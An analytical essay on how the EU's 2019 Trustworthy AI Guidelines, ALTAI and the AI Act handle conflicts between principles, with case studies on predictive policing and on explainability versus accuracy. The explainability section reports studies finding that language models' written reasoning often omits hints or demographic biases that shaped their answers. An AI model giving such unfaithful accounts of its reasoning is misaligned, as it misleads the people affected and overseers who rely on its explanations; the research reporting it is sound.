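# Conflicts between principles in the EU's Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy AI

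## What the Guidelines say when principles conflict

The Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy AI (the Guidelines) are a non-binding European document on how organisations should build and use artificial intelligence. The High-Level Expert Group on Artificial Intelligence (AI HLEG), 52 experts whom the European Commission appointed in 2018, published them on 8 April 2019. The Guidelines contain four ethical principles and seven more concrete requirements, and the group admitted that these can conflict. For instance, a company that wants to know whether its hiring software disadvantages an ethnic minority may have to record applicants' ethnicity, which reduces their privacy. A tension is a situation like this, where serving one principle or requirement better means serving another worse. A trade-off is the decision that settles a tension by giving up some of one value for some of another.

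The Guidelines are meant mainly for "AI practitioners". Smuha (2019) explains in *The EU Approach to Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence* that the term covers any person or organisation that develops, deploys or uses AI, apart from consumers and other end-users. Nathalie Smuha, a lawyer at KU Leuven, coordinated the group at the Commission, and much of what outsiders know about the drafting comes from her article.

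The group drew its four principles from the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights and from international human rights law:

- Respect for human autonomy: people who deal with an AI system keep effective control over their own decisions.
- Prevention of harm: AI systems should neither cause harm nor make existing harm worse.
- Fairness: benefits and costs fall justly, without unfair bias, and people can contest decisions and obtain redress.
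- Explicability: AI processes are transparent, and decisions are, as far as possible, explainable to those affected.

The group derived the seven requirements from these principles. The European Commission's official page for the document, *Ethics guidelines for trustworthy AI* (2019), lists human agency and oversight first, which means that people can make informed decisions and keep watch over the system. Next are technical robustness and safety, which include accuracy, followed by privacy and data governance. Transparency includes explaining decisions to the people concerned. The last three are diversity, non-discrimination and fairness; societal and environmental well-being; and accountability. Accountability covers responsibility for a system and its outcomes, including audits and redress. The group also put its instructions on trade-offs under this heading.

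### The two passages on conflict

The first passage, "Tensions between the principles", is in Chapter I, the most abstract part of the Guidelines. The group wrote there that such tensions have no fixed solution, and gave one example, predictive policing, in which prevention of harm conflicts with human autonomy. It called for "methods of accountable deliberation" to deal with these conflicts, and tied that call to the EU's commitment to democratic engagement, due process and open political participation. It added that a system's overall benefits should substantially exceed the foreseeable risks to individuals, but did not say how to measure either. It also conceded that practitioners cannot be expected to find the right answer from principles this abstract, though it said they should still reason from evidence rather than intuition.

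The second passage, "Trade-offs", is in Chapter II and concerns conflicts between the requirements, such as the one between explainability and accuracy that the group names under transparency. It is more practical, and amounts to a procedure:

1. Identify the interests and values that the system affects.
2. If they conflict, acknowledge the trade-off explicitly.
3. Evaluate the trade-off by the risk it poses to ethical principles, including fundamental rights.
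4. Decide, and give reasons for the decision.
5. Document the decision properly.
6. Answer for the way the decision was made. This duty falls on the decision-maker.
7. Keep reviewing whether the decision is still appropriate, so that the system can change where needed.

Most of these steps concern how the decision is made. Only the third concerns what is decided, and it relies on the same principles that produced the conflict. A practitioner who follows all seven will have a record that an auditor or a court can examine. Two practitioners could follow them with equal care and still reach opposite results, which is why critics later complained about the missing method.

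The group set two limits on trade-offs. First, some fundamental rights, and the principles that go with them, are absolute and cannot be balanced against other considerations; human dignity is the only example given. Second, where nobody can identify an ethically acceptable trade-off, the development, deployment and use of the system "should not proceed in that form" (quoted in Smuha).

Both limits are narrower than they may look. Most of the rights at issue in disputes over AI are not absolute. The Charter allows the law to restrict privacy, for example, if the restriction is proportionate, meaning that it suits its aim, goes no further than needed and does not do more harm than good. So the first limit will seldom decide a case alone. The stop rule reaches further, since it applies to any value, but its closing words, "in that form", mean that it blocks only a particular design, and the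 makers are free to propose another. The paragraph also gives no outside body the task of judging whether a trade-off is acceptable, so that judgement rests, at least at first, with the organisation that wants to use the system.

The Guidelines call for public deliberation to resolve conflicts in Chapter I, but in Chapter II a single decision-maker weighs the values and answers for the result. The group did not state which conflicts belong to the public and which to the practitioner. Leaving conflicts between principles to politics and conflicts between requirements to engineers and managers would not solve this, because the requirements come from the principles. The group linked privacy to prevention of harm and non-discrimination to fairness, so a conflict between privacy and non-discrimination is also a conflict between those two principles. A police authority considering a prediction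 tool could read the Guidelines carefully and still not know whether it or the parliament should make the choice.

### What the consultation added

The AI HLEG published a first draft on 18 December 2018 and received more than 500 comments during a six-week consultation on the European AI Alliance, the Commission's online forum. According to Smuha, commenters asked for guidance on tensions that arise when several principles or requirements apply together, and the group added the section on trade-offs in response. She also reports that the addition came with a warning that it did not mean principles can or should always be balanced against each other. Inside Privacy, a law-firm blog, also noted that the final text goes further than the draft on reconciling competing ethical requirements.

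The High-Level Expert Group on AI's *Draft Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy AI* (2018) already contained a short paragraph on tensions between the point of view of the individual and that of society. The group wrote that there was "no set way" to deal with them. It advised going back to the principles and to the rights in the EU Treaties and Charter, and having an ethics expert accompany the design and deployment of the system. In a separate list of key guidance, the group noted that transparency can enable misuse and that identifying and correcting bias may conflict with privacy protections. It asked practitioners to "communicate and document these trade-offs".

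The duty to document therefore predates the consultation. The final version added the call for public deliberation, the absolute rights, the stop rule, the accountable decision-maker and the continuing review. It also dropped both concrete examples from the corresponding line of key guidance, which now refers to tensions only in general terms.

The final version also dropped the draft's fifth principle, beneficence, or "do good", whose inclusion Smuha lists among the most controversial points in the group. People who hope for a benefit from AI now have to weigh it under another principle. The Guidelines, for example, treat crime reduction as prevention of harm.

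### The dispute over softened prohibitions

Thomas Metzinger, a philosopher at the University of Mainz and a member of the group, thought that the drafting had weakened the document where it mattered most. In April 2019 he wrote in the Berlin newspaper *Der Tagesspiegel*, under the headline "Ethics washing made in Europe", that he had worked on "red lines", uses of AI that Europe should never permit, such as lethal autonomous weapons and the scoring of citizens by the state. By his account, industry representatives and other members who wanted a positive vision insisted on removing the phrase, and the group settled on "critical concerns". Metzinger called the finished guidelines lukewarm and deliberately vague, though he also thought they were the best of their kind in the world.

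This bears directly on trade-offs, because a red line is a value that nobody may put on the scales. The published texts support part of Metzinger's account. The High-Level Expert Group on AI already used the heading "Critical concerns raised by AI" in December 2018, with a note that members had not agreed on how serious the concerns were, so any fight over the label took place before the public saw a draft. On citizen scoring the softening is visible between the two versions. The draft contained a flat statement that citizens should never be subject to systematic scoring by government. That statement is missing from the final text, in which scoring is acceptable if it has a clear justification and the measures are proportionate and fair. A prohibition became a balancing test. (The draft was not consistent either: a few pages after the flat statement, the group treated mass scoring as a danger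 "especially" when it was disproportionate or lacked a legitimate purpose.)

Smuha defends the group, but mostly against a different charge, that the Guidelines bind nobody. She replies that the Commission had explicitly asked for non-binding guidelines and that expert groups have no power to make law, so the complaint was "misplaced or, at the very least, wrongly addressed". In her view, ethics and law complement each other, and the same group was also asked to advise on new legislation. Even if she is right, the wording may still have become weaker than it needed to be, since a non-binding text can contain a firm prohibition, as the draft did.

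Her account of the procedure is closer to Metzinger's point. The group worked by consensus, so no set of stakeholders could impose its views on the others. Every member had the right to write a dissenting opinion, and none did. On the most contested questions, such as whether to mention artificial general intelligence, members often did not split along the lines of industry, academia and civil society. This is some evidence that industry did not simply capture the group. But consensus among 52 people, on a nine-month timetable that members criticised, gives each camp something close to a veto over firm language. One would expect such a process to produce soft wording even if nobody acted in bad faith.

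### From the pilot list to ALTAI

Chapter III of the Guidelines lists questions for practitioners based on the requirements. The questions on trade-offs cover whether the organisation had a mechanism for identifying the interests and values involved and the possible trade-offs between them, how it decided on such trade-offs, and whether it documented the decision. Organisations tested this pilot list from 26 June to 1 December 2019. In July 2020 the AI HLEG issued a revised version, the Assessment List for Trustworthy AI (ALTAI).

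*The Assessment List for Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence (ALTAI) for self assessment*, by the High-Level Expert Group on AI, puts its instructions on trade-offs under risk management, within accountability. They follow the 2019 paragraph almost word for word. Practitioners should still identify interests and values, acknowledge conflicts, evaluate them by their risk to ethical principles and now also to safety, and document a well-reasoned decision. The list includes a matching question on whether the organisation's monitoring process records conflicts between requirements or principles and explains the trade-offs made.

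ALTAI omits two sentences of the original paragraph. One is the stop rule, and the other made the decision-maker accountable for the trade-off and required continual review. The second omission matters less because ALTAI has other questions on monitoring and accountability. Nothing in the paragraph replaces the stop rule. The closest text is the glossary's definition of "human-in-command" oversight, which includes the option of not using an AI system in a particular situation, whereas the Guidelines stated a duty to refrain.

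The group did not explain the omission. The ALTAI website, *The Assessment List for Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence*, describes the revision as a response to feedback from the pilot, meant to shorten the list, reduce overlaps and clearly separate legal obligations from recommendations. Those aims might well have led an editor to cut a sentence that sounded like a legal ban in a voluntary questionnaire. An organisation that works only from ALTAI will learn that it must write down its trade-offs, but the paragraph on trade-offs no longer states that some of them should end the project.

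### What the AI Act took over

The binding rules came later. In June 2019 the AI HLEG recommended, as Smuha recounts, that the EU explore regulation for the "critical concerns" and consider mandatory traceability, auditability and advance oversight for AI systems with a significant impact on people's lives. The AI Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, sorts uses of AI by risk:

| Tier | What the Act does |
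|---|---|
| Prohibited practices | Bans them, in some cases with conditions or exceptions |
| High-risk systems, such as those for hiring, credit scoring or policing | Permits them under detailed duties, including risk management, data quality, documentation, human oversight and accuracy |
| Other systems | Requires disclosure in some cases, for example that a user is talking to a machine, and otherwise adds few duties |

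For the first tier, the legislature made the trade-off itself. Social scoring is prohibited, so one of Metzinger's red lines has since become law, although the ban covers only scoring that leads to unjustified or disproportionate treatment, or to detrimental treatment in an unrelated context. In the high-risk tier, the companies and authorities concerned still do much of the weighing. Under Article 9, providers are to seek "an appropriate balance" when they implement the Act's requirements together, which is about the closest the Act comes to the 2019 trade-off procedure.

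The Act mentions the Guidelines in Recital 27, which is part of its explanatory preamble and creates no duties of its own. The recital, which the law firm Mishcon de Reya reproduces as *Recital 27*, lists the seven requirements as "non-binding ethical principles" and explains what six of them mean. It does not define accountability, the requirement under which the group had put its rules on trade-offs.

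The Act's original prohibitions have applied since 2 February 2025. The high-risk duties were due to apply from August 2026, but in July 2026 the EU postponed them through Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, the Digital Omnibus on AI. They now apply from 2 December 2027 for the uses that the Act lists as high-risk, such as hiring, credit scoring and policing, and from 2 August 2028 for AI built into products that EU safety law already covers, such as medical devices.

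## Predictive policing: preventing crime against personal freedom

Predictive policing uses statistical models to forecast crime from police records and other data. In the AI HLEG's example, such systems may help to reduce crime, but they involve surveillance that limits people's liberty and privacy. The group gave no evidence that the systems reduce crime. There is a trade-off only if they do, so it matters how much crime they prevent as well as how far they intrude.

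### Forecasts about places and scores for persons

In the doctoral thesis *To police the future, from data to deployment*, Allen (2026) follows the usual division of predictive policing tools into place-based and person-based systems. A place-based system needs only the type, time and location of past crimes to map where police should patrol. Because it names nobody, it intrudes little on privacy. It can still restrict the liberty of people who live in the marked streets or pass through them, since they may face more stops and questions regardless of what they have done.

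A person-based system needs records about identifiable people, such as their arrests and associates, to produce a score or a list of names. Everyone in the database loses some privacy, including people with low scores, and those with high scores may get police visits or come under suspicion. The data can go far beyond crime. In June 2026 Wilding and Burgess, in *Police built a sprawling crime-prediction machine. Some results couldn’t be trusted*, described a database on close to half a million people in the English city of Bristol. It held police intelligence, mental health records and data on free school meals, and for years few of those people knew about it.

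### Whether the forecasts reduce crime

The best-known favourable result comes from Los Angeles. Mohler, Short and colleagues (2015), in *Randomized controlled field trials of predictive policing*, adapted a model that seismologists use for earthquake aftershocks. It divides a police division into squares of 150 by 150 metres and estimates the rate of crime in each square at time t:

λ(t) = μ + Σ θω e^(−ω(t − tᵢ))

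Here μ is the square's long-run rate, which the model estimates from the past 365 days. The sum runs over earlier crimes in the square, at times tᵢ. Each crime raises the expected rate, and the effect fades at speed ω. The parameter θ is the average number of further crimes that one crime sets off.

The trial covered 510 days in three divisions between November 2011 and January 2013. Each day, the model and a crime analyst separately marked 20 squares per shift, and a random draw decided which map officers received. The maps looked alike, and officers did not know there were two kinds. They were told to spend spare time in the squares, using whatever tactics they chose. About 4.2% of burglaries, car thefts and thefts from cars occurred in the model's squares, compared with 2.2% in the analysts'. The team estimated that, at average patrol levels, the model's maps led to 4.3 fewer crimes a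 week in each division, a fall of 7.4%.

That figure compares patrols in the model's squares with no such patrols. The estimate for the analysts' maps was less than half as large and not statistically significant, but the difference between the two estimates is also uncertain. It is about 0.5 crimes per 1,000 minutes of patrol, with a standard error of about 0.7 if the estimates are treated as independent. The trial also randomised only the maps, not the patrol time. Officers probably have less spare time on days with many crimes, which could produce part of the association between more patrol and less crime. Two of the paper's authors had co-founded PredPol, a company that sells such forecasts, and three more sat on its advisory board. The trial is good evidence that the model predicted crime better than the analysts did, but much weaker evidence that it prevented more crime.

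A randomised trial of predictive policing in Shreveport, Louisiana, by the research organisation RAND found no meaningful drop in property crime, according to the R Street Institute's *What Works in American Policing, Part 6*. Police in Kent, England, had hosted the accuracy tests for the Los Angeles study, and there too the model predicted crime more accurately than the local analyst. The force later cancelled its PredPol contract because, according to Wilding and Burgess, it had found it "challenging" to show that the program reduced crime. Much of the benefit may come from the patrols themselves, whether a model or an analyst chooses the locations. The Home Office's *Hot spot policing in England and Wales, year ending March 2023* cites an earlier estimate that funded patrols cut violence and robbery in hot spots by 7% on the days they took place, though this estimate covers different crimes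 and smaller areas than the Los Angeles figure.

The evidence of benefit is even weaker for scores about individuals. In 2013 the Chicago police put 426 people on a Strategic Subjects List of those at highest risk of gun violence. The model counted how often a person had been arrested with someone who later became a homicide victim, or with an associate of such a victim. *Predictions put into practice* (Saunders, Hunt and Hollywood, 2016) compared people on the list with people not on it who had similar risk scores, criminal records and other traits. After a year, those on the list were no less likely to be shot or killed. Homicides in the city were falling, but the decline had begun before the list was created.

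The list changed how police treated people. Those on it were 39% more likely to have some recorded interaction with the police and 2.88 times as likely to be arrested for a shooting, though the second figure is based on nine arrests, against five in the matched group. The model predicted who might be killed, but the police told the researchers that they looked for suspects on the list after a shooting.

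The pilot was a poor test of prevention, since commanders received almost no guidance on what to do with the names and most did little beyond increasing contact with the people listed. It does show that a list can burden the people on it without preventing crime. The scoring later spread well beyond the first 426 people. The civil-rights group Upturn (2017) found 127,513 people in the later data who had never been arrested or shot, and about 90,000 of them counted as high risk.

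A more recent investigation by Wilding and Burgess, for the newsroom Liberty Investigates and the magazine *WIRED*, found that Avon and Somerset Police, the force that covers Bristol, built at least 23 predictive models. (Liberty, the newsroom's parent organisation, supports a man who is preparing a legal challenge to the system.) One of the models supports an app designed to hold data on around 300,000 people. In the force's audit data from July 2025, that model identified only one in three of the people who went on to offend, and one in four of the people it flagged did not offend. For more than three years, a burglary model was right about fewer than one in ten of the people it flagged, although the force says it never deployed that model.

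Bristol's council had stopped using two models of child exploitation by June 2023, after staff lost trust in them, and neither the council nor the police appears to have recorded the decision. The force says it is looking for an independent party to review its models. This doesn't show whether the scores prevented any crime, but a force that cannot reconstruct how it built a model, or why it stopped using one, has not kept the kind of record the Guidelines ask for.

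### How past policing shapes forecasts

Models learn from recorded crime, which depends partly on where police have looked. Suppose two districts have the same amount of drug dealing, but officers patrol one of them more. They make more arrests there, so the model ranks that district higher and police send more officers. The resulting arrests make the forecast seem right and enter the data for the next one. Chappell's *NYU Study Shows ‘Predictive Policing Systems’ Promote Bad Data, Bad Policing* reports on a New York University study that raised this concern about at least 13 cities whose police already had a record of misconduct.

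The strength of the effect depends on the data. The Los Angeles model used reports of burglary and theft, which mostly come from victims, so it should be less exposed than a model trained on drug arrests. Its predictions were still very concentrated. In one division, 62% of the squares on its map were still there 30 days later, compared with 3% of the analysts' squares. The residents of those blocks would bear most of the burden if such a system ran permanently. Mohler and colleagues did not log what officers did inside the squares, so the trial estimated how many crimes were prevented but not how many people were stopped or searched.

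Chicago's list relied on arrests, which could create a feedback loop in which more police contact leads to more joint arrests, and those raise scores. Saunders and colleagues found more contact but no statistically significant rise in arrests overall, so the loop remains a risk that their study did not confirm.

### What the AI Act bans and what it allows

The EU legislature did not treat predictive policing as a single case:

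| Police tool | Treatment under the AI Act |
|---|---|
| Predictions of a person's offending that rest solely on profiling or personality traits | Banned |
| Other tools that assess a person's risk of offending | High-risk, so lawful under detailed duties |
| Forecasts about places | Outside the ban and absent from the list of high-risk uses |
| Live facial recognition in public places | Banned, with exceptions that need prior authorisation |

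The ban on individual predictions is in Article 5(1)(d) of the AI Act, and the amended text in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) retains it. Profiling means the automated use of personal data to evaluate someone, for example to predict their behaviour. The ban does not apply to a system that supports a human assessment of someone's involvement in a crime, if that assessment already rests on objective and verifiable facts directly linked to criminal activity.

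The scope of the ban depends heavily on the word "solely". Under the European Commission's non-binding guidance of February 2025, *EU Commission guidelines on prohibited AI practices established by the AI Act*, other elements can take a system outside the ban only if they are "real, substantial and meaningful", so adding a token data point is not enough. The Commission gives examples of both banned and lawful systems. A tool that predicts terrorism from age, nationality, address, type of car and marital status is presumably banned, and one that rates children as future offenders because a sibling or friend has a high score probably is too. A tool that helps a judge decide on detention before trial is lawful, as is one that helps police who already have evidence that two suspects tried to buy weapons.

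Chicago's list would be a hard case under the ban. It scored people by their associates, much like the banned example about children. But the model predicted who would become a victim, and the ban covers only predictions of offending. A court might have to decide whether the ban depends on the model's design or on how police used it.

Forecasts about places fall outside the ban because, in principle, they do not assess any particular person. However, the European Commission treats a system as person-based if it uses a neighbourhood's risk score to profile someone who lives there. The Act's list of high-risk police uses, as adopted in 2024, also concerns tools aimed at persons, so forecasts purely about places seem to escape the high-risk duties as well. One of those duties, in Article 10, is to examine data for bias, especially where a system's outputs influence its later inputs. This feedback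 can occur when forecast maps send patrols back to the same streets, but the duty does not seem to cover those maps. Data protection law and national police law still apply to them.

### Live facial recognition and the test of proportionality

The rules on live facial recognition are much more detailed. Article 5(1)(h) prohibits police from using "real-time" remote biometric identification in publicly accessible spaces, which in practice mostly means cameras that compare the faces of passers-by with a watchlist. There are exceptions for three purposes, and the use must be strictly necessary for one of them:

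- searching for specific victims of abduction, trafficking or sexual exploitation, or for missing persons;
- preventing a specific, substantial and imminent threat to life or physical safety, or a genuine threat of a terrorist attack;
- finding or identifying a suspect in a listed serious crime that carries a maximum sentence of at least four years.

Even then, a country must first pass a law that allows such use, and it may set stricter limits. Police may use the system only to confirm the identity of a person they are specifically looking for. They need prior authorisation from a court or an independent authority whose decision is binding. In urgent cases they may start without it, but they must apply within 24 hours. If the authority refuses, they must stop at once and delete the data and results. Police must also notify the market surveillance and data protection authorities of each use.

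The authority must apply the Charter's proportionality test for restrictions of rights such as privacy. Article 5(2) partly specifies the last step, which weighs the gain from the restriction against the harm it does. The authority must consider the seriousness, likelihood and scale of both the harm that would occur without the system and the consequences of using it for the rights of everyone concerned, including people who only walk past the camera.

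If a court applied the same test to a crime forecast, the evidence from the trials would matter at every step. A police force that could not show that its tool reduces crime would struggle at the first step, however small the intrusion. If ordinary hot spot patrols worked about as well, the force would also have to explain why it needs to score individuals.

### The fundamental rights impact assessment

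The fundamental rights impact assessment is the closest thing in the Act to such an exercise for high-risk tools. Article 27, as adopted in 2024, requires public bodies to complete one before they first use most of the listed high-risk systems. When the high-risk duties apply in December 2027, a police force with an individual risk tool would therefore have to complete one. The same rule covers private organisations that provide public services, and companies must also complete an assessment if they use AI for credit scoring or to price life and health insurance.

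The assessment describes how and why the organisation will use the system, for how long and how often, and which groups of people it is likely to affect. It also lists the specific risks of harm to those groups, how people will oversee the system, and what the organisation will do if the harm occurs, including how people can complain. The organisation sends the results to the market surveillance authority.

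The assessment under Article 27 does not require an organisation to estimate a system's benefit, compare it with the harms or give up the system if the harms are greater. A police force could list every risk correctly and propose sensible safeguards without asking whether its tool prevents crime. In that respect the assessment is less demanding than the 2019 Guidelines, under which practitioners were at least expected to acknowledge and evaluate the trade-off. For live facial recognition, however, police must complete the assessment and also persuade an outside authority that the use is proportionate.

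### The dispute over "solely"

The European Parliament voted in June 2023 for a wider ban, without the word "solely", which would also have covered predictions based on a person's location or past criminal behaviour. It later agreed a narrower version with national governments. Fair Trials and European Digital Rights, two groups that had campaigned for a full ban, regard the result as a partial ban. They argue that "solely" leaves most systems lawful, because police tools rarely rely on personality or demographics alone and nearly always include police records.

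Governments and police reply that a wider ban would make people less safe. The European Commission partly agrees, noting that prediction can help forces with scarce resources act before a crime happens. The Act does not bind Britain, where the College of Policing sets standards for police in England and Wales. Its head, Andy Marsh, who used to run Avon and Somerset Police, told interviewers that the college was examining around 100 AI tools already in use. He wants to test them rigorously and then spread those that work.

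The rights groups seem right that the ban is narrow, but its exact scope is still unclear. For example, it is unclear whether an old conviction is enough of a "fact" to justify scoring someone whom nobody currently suspects of anything. The Commission's examples accept past offences in decisions about prisoners and people serving sentences, which is a different situation. No regulator had tested the point by early 2026, when the Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act* found that no authority had announced enforcement of the Act's prohibitions.

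Some predictive policing tools could plausibly improve safety, but there is little published evidence that they do, especially for those that score individuals. Chicago's pilot was too weakly implemented to show that such scores cannot work. Still, under a proportionality test the state must justify restricting personal freedom, so a lack of evidence counts against the tool.

Article 5(1)(d) of the AI Act does prohibit one unacceptable trade-off. A police force cannot defend a banned tool by proving that it works, because the ban rests on the principle that people should be judged on what they have done. But the ban shares a weakness with the Guidelines, which say that a system without an acceptable trade-off should not proceed "in that form". Both allow a modified system, and under the ban a developer may go ahead after adding substantial facts about a person's conduct. For live facial recognition,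 the legislature mostly chose a balancing test and gave the decision to a kind of outside body that the Guidelines never provided.

The Act has no general rule against other individual risk tools whose harms outweigh their benefits. The closest is Article 9, which requires the remaining risk in a high-risk system to be acceptable, but the provider decides whether it is. That requirement does not apply to forecasts about places, although of all kinds of predictive policing they have the best evidence of a benefit and the clearest risk of sending police back to the same neighbourhoods.

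## Explaining decisions against getting them right

The AI HLEG wrote in 2019 that making a system easier to explain may reduce its accuracy, and that making it more accurate may make it harder to explain. This remark appears among the requirements, but the conflict is also between principles. The group treated accuracy as part of technical robustness and safety, which it linked to prevention of harm, since a wrong diagnosis or a wrongly refused loan hurts someone. Explanation comes under the principle of explicability. If a hospital picks the more accurate of two diagnostic models even though nobody can explain how it works, it gives up some explicability to prevent harm.

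The two principles also support each other. People who understand a decision can spot a mistake in it and ask for a correction, so explanations prevent some harm. How hard the choice is depends on how much accuracy a model loses when it is built so that people can understand it, and on how many mistakes explanations help to correct.

### Readable models and explanations added afterwards

A model is readable if a person can follow its whole calculation. A bank might give points for income and years in a job, subtract points for missed payments, and refuse anyone who scores below 100. An applicant who scores 92 can redo the sum and see that one missed payment made the difference. An opaque model, such as a large neural network, combines its inputs through so many numerical weights that nobody can follow the calculation, even with full access to it.

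Developers often explain an opaque model by fitting a simpler model to its outputs and presenting the simpler one as the explanation. In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin (2018) objects to this practice in high-stakes decisions. She points out that such an explanation cannot be entirely faithful, because a perfect copy would make the original unnecessary. If the copy agrees with the original in 90% of cases, it is wrong in the other 10%, and the person affected cannot tell whether theirs is one of them.

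A model that closely copies another model's predictions may still rely on different factors. Rudin's example is COMPAS, a commercial score that American courts use to predict reoffending. Journalists at ProPublica fitted a simple model to its scores, found that race helped to predict them, and accused COMPAS of depending on race. But age and criminal record correlate with race in the data, so the journalists could have got the same result even if COMPAS did not use race as an input. Rudin would call such models "summaries of predictions" rather than explanations.

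### Whether readable models are less accurate

Rudin also called it a myth that readable models are necessarily less accurate. Her argument is strongest for structured data, such as tables with columns for age or income, where simple and complex methods often perform about equally well once the data has been carefully prepared. A model with three rules, using only age and past crimes, predicted reoffending as accurately as COMPAS, which needs a form with more than 130 entries for each person. If clerks got 1% of those entries wrong, about 73% of forms would contain at least one mistake.

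In a project on electrical failures in New York, the algorithms that Rudin's team tried differed in performance by at most 1% on a fixed dataset. Readable models helped the team find and correct errors in the data, which improved the forecasts significantly. These examples come from Rudin's own areas of work, and reoffending is so hard to predict that there may have been no further patterns for a complex model to find. The examples refute the idea that opaque models are always more accurate, but they do not show how often they are.

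In *It's Just Not That Simple* (2022), Bell, Solano-Kamaiko and colleagues examined the other half of the assumption, that people understand "readable" models better. They compared readable and opaque models in two areas of public policy. Participants tried to predict what a model would do and rated their own understanding of it. The team found no direct trade-off between accuracy and explainability, but readable models were not clearly easier to understand, and more information about a model sometimes confused people. These findings weaken the case for assuming that a simple model will help the person affected. They do not answer Rudin's objection, though, because someone can predict a model's usual behaviour without knowing how it reached a particular result.

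More recent work on tabular data has mixed results. *Challenging the Performance-Interpretability Trade-off* (Kruschel, Hambauer and colleagues, 2025) compared seven readable models, which fit a separate curve for each factor and add up the results, with seven common alternatives on 20 datasets. It found no strict trade-off between accuracy and readability. *Accurate predictions on small data with a tabular foundation model* (Hollmann, Müller and colleagues, 2025) introduced a large neural network trained in advance on millions of artificial tables. On datasets of up to 10,000 rows, it clearly beat the previous best methods, even after they had been tuned for hours. A bank therefore cannot assume that a readable model loses no accuracy, or that it loses a lot. It has to build a good readable model and compare it with the less readable alternative on its own data.

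### Large models and the reasons they state

The gap is much wider for text, images and speech. No readable model comes close to a large language model at summarising a medical history or judging an essay, and Rudin accepts that deep learning brought major gains in computer vision. An employer that wants software to assess free-text applications faces a conflict between accuracy and explainability. It can reduce this conflict by using a language model to extract facts that a person can check against the text, such as years of experience, and a readable model to score them. This works only if a short list of facts captures what matters in the application.

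Language models can also write out reasons for their answers, but even fluent reasons are not enough, because they can leave out what influenced the answer. In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), Chen, Benton and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic added hints to test questions, such as a remark that a professor favoured a certain answer. When a hint changed the model's answer, they checked whether its written reasoning mentioned the hint. Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned it 25% of the time on average, and the Chinese model DeepSeek R1 39%. Newer models have replaced both, so the percentages are dated.

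Karvonen and Marks found the same problem in hiring (*Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, 2025). They gave several language models CVs that differed in the candidate's apparent race and gender. When the instructions included realistic details about the employer, interview rates differed by up to 12%, in favour of Black and female candidates. The models' written reasoning gave no sign of this. If a rejected candidate had received that reasoning as an explanation, it would have hidden a possible ground for a discrimination claim.

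Explanations can also get worse while accuracy stays the same. Ferrario's *High-Risk AI Systems and the Problem of Identity* (2026) describes an illustrative case of a hospital system that sorts emergency patients by priority. After a series of updates, its accuracy is stable, but its explanations become so uniform across patients that doctors can no longer use them when talking with families. A provider that monitored only the error rate would not detect the change.

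### When the less accurate model leaves fewer errors

A less accurate model can still do less harm if people find and correct more of its mistakes. Suppose that an organisation makes 10,000 decisions (all numbers here are invented):

| | Opaque model | Readable model |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong decisions | 800 | 1,000 |
| Share of them that appeals correct | 10% | 30% |
| Corrected | 80 | 300 |
| Errors that remain | 720 | 700 |

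The readable model ends up with slightly fewer errors than the opaque one. It keeps this advantage only if appeals correct more than 28% of its errors. The result also assumes that appeals never overturn a correct decision. If the readable model led to 20 more such reversals than the opaque one, its advantage would be gone.

To rely on this argument, an organisation would first need the error rates of both models on the same cases. These are hard to measure in lending, because a refused applicant never gets the chance to repay. To measure them, the bank might have to lend to a random sample of applicants it would normally refuse.

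The organisation would also need to know what share of all wrong decisions appeals correct. This differs from the success rate of filed appeals, because many people never appeal and nobody appeals against a loan they should not have received. If half of the readable model's 1,000 errors were loans wrongly granted, appeals would have to correct 60% of the wrongful refusals to reach 30% overall. The organisation could test whether readability causes the difference by randomly assigning similar cases to the two models and having reviewers check a sample of outcomes, including uncontested ones. It would also have to decide how much each kind of error matters, since a wrongly refused operation is worse than a delayed one.

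### What the AI Act requires

Article 13 of the AI Act, in the amended text that Osborne Clarke reproduces, requires a high-risk system to be "sufficiently transparent" for deployers, the organisations that use it, to interpret its output and use it appropriately. The Act does not require readable models. The provider, which develops the system or sells it under its own name, must supply instructions that describe the system's accuracy, its known risks and, "where applicable", its technical means of explaining an output.

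Article 15 requires "an appropriate level of accuracy" but sets no minimum figure. Providers must declare the level of accuracy in the instructions. The Commission is to encourage benchmarks and measurement methods, but these would not by themselves determine how many errors are acceptable.

Under Article 86, a person affected by a decision can demand an explanation if the deployer based it on the output of a listed high-risk system. The decision must have legal or similarly significant effects that the person considers harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. The deployer must provide "clear and meaningful explanations of the role of the AI system" and of the main elements of the decision. Systems for critical infrastructure are exempt, other laws may restrict the right, and it applies only where other EU law does not already provide it.

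A bank might satisfy Article 86 by stating that a credit score weighed heavily in its refusal and that high existing debts were the main reason. The article does not clearly require the bank to explain how the model turned those debts into a score. The bank may not know this itself, because the provider must give it instructions for use but not the full technical file.

The July 2026 amendment did not postpone Article 86, which has formally applied since 2 August 2026, but the rules that classify systems as high-risk apply only from December 2027. It is therefore unclear whether anyone can use the right before then. Systems already on the market at that point will generally come under the Act only if their design later changes significantly, although those meant for public authorities must comply by August 2030.

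### The Court of Justice on automated credit decisions

Data protection law already gives a stronger right in some cases. In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), a case before the Court of Justice of the European Union, a mobile phone operator had refused a woman a €10-a-month contract because an automated assessment found her credit standing too low. Dun & Bradstreet, which had made the assessment, explained only that it had given certain socio-demographic data equal weight. The information it supplied, including a score, suggested that her credit standing was very good.

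An Austrian court ruled in 2019 that the company owed CK more information, but the city of Vienna declined to enforce the ruling. In the dispute that followed, a court-appointed expert thought she should receive the mathematical formula, the value assigned to her for each factor, and a list of scores covering a year. The Austrian judges then asked the Court of Justice what the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's data protection law, requires.

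The Court held that a person subject to such a decision has a right to an explanation of the "procedure and principles actually applied" to their data. The explanation must be concise and intelligible, so a complex formula or a description of every step is not enough. The company must provide it even if the system is complex. The Court suggested that it might be enough to tell people how far a change in their data would have led to a different result.

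That suggestion matters for the conflict with accuracy, because a company can produce such an explanation without a readable model. For instance, it can rerun the opaque model with a higher income and report whether the answer changes. The result accurately describes how the model responds to that change, but it reveals little about the rest of the calculation, and the company can choose which changes to report. An explanation based on an imitation of the model is more doubtful after the judgment, since the imitation may show principles that the company did not apply.

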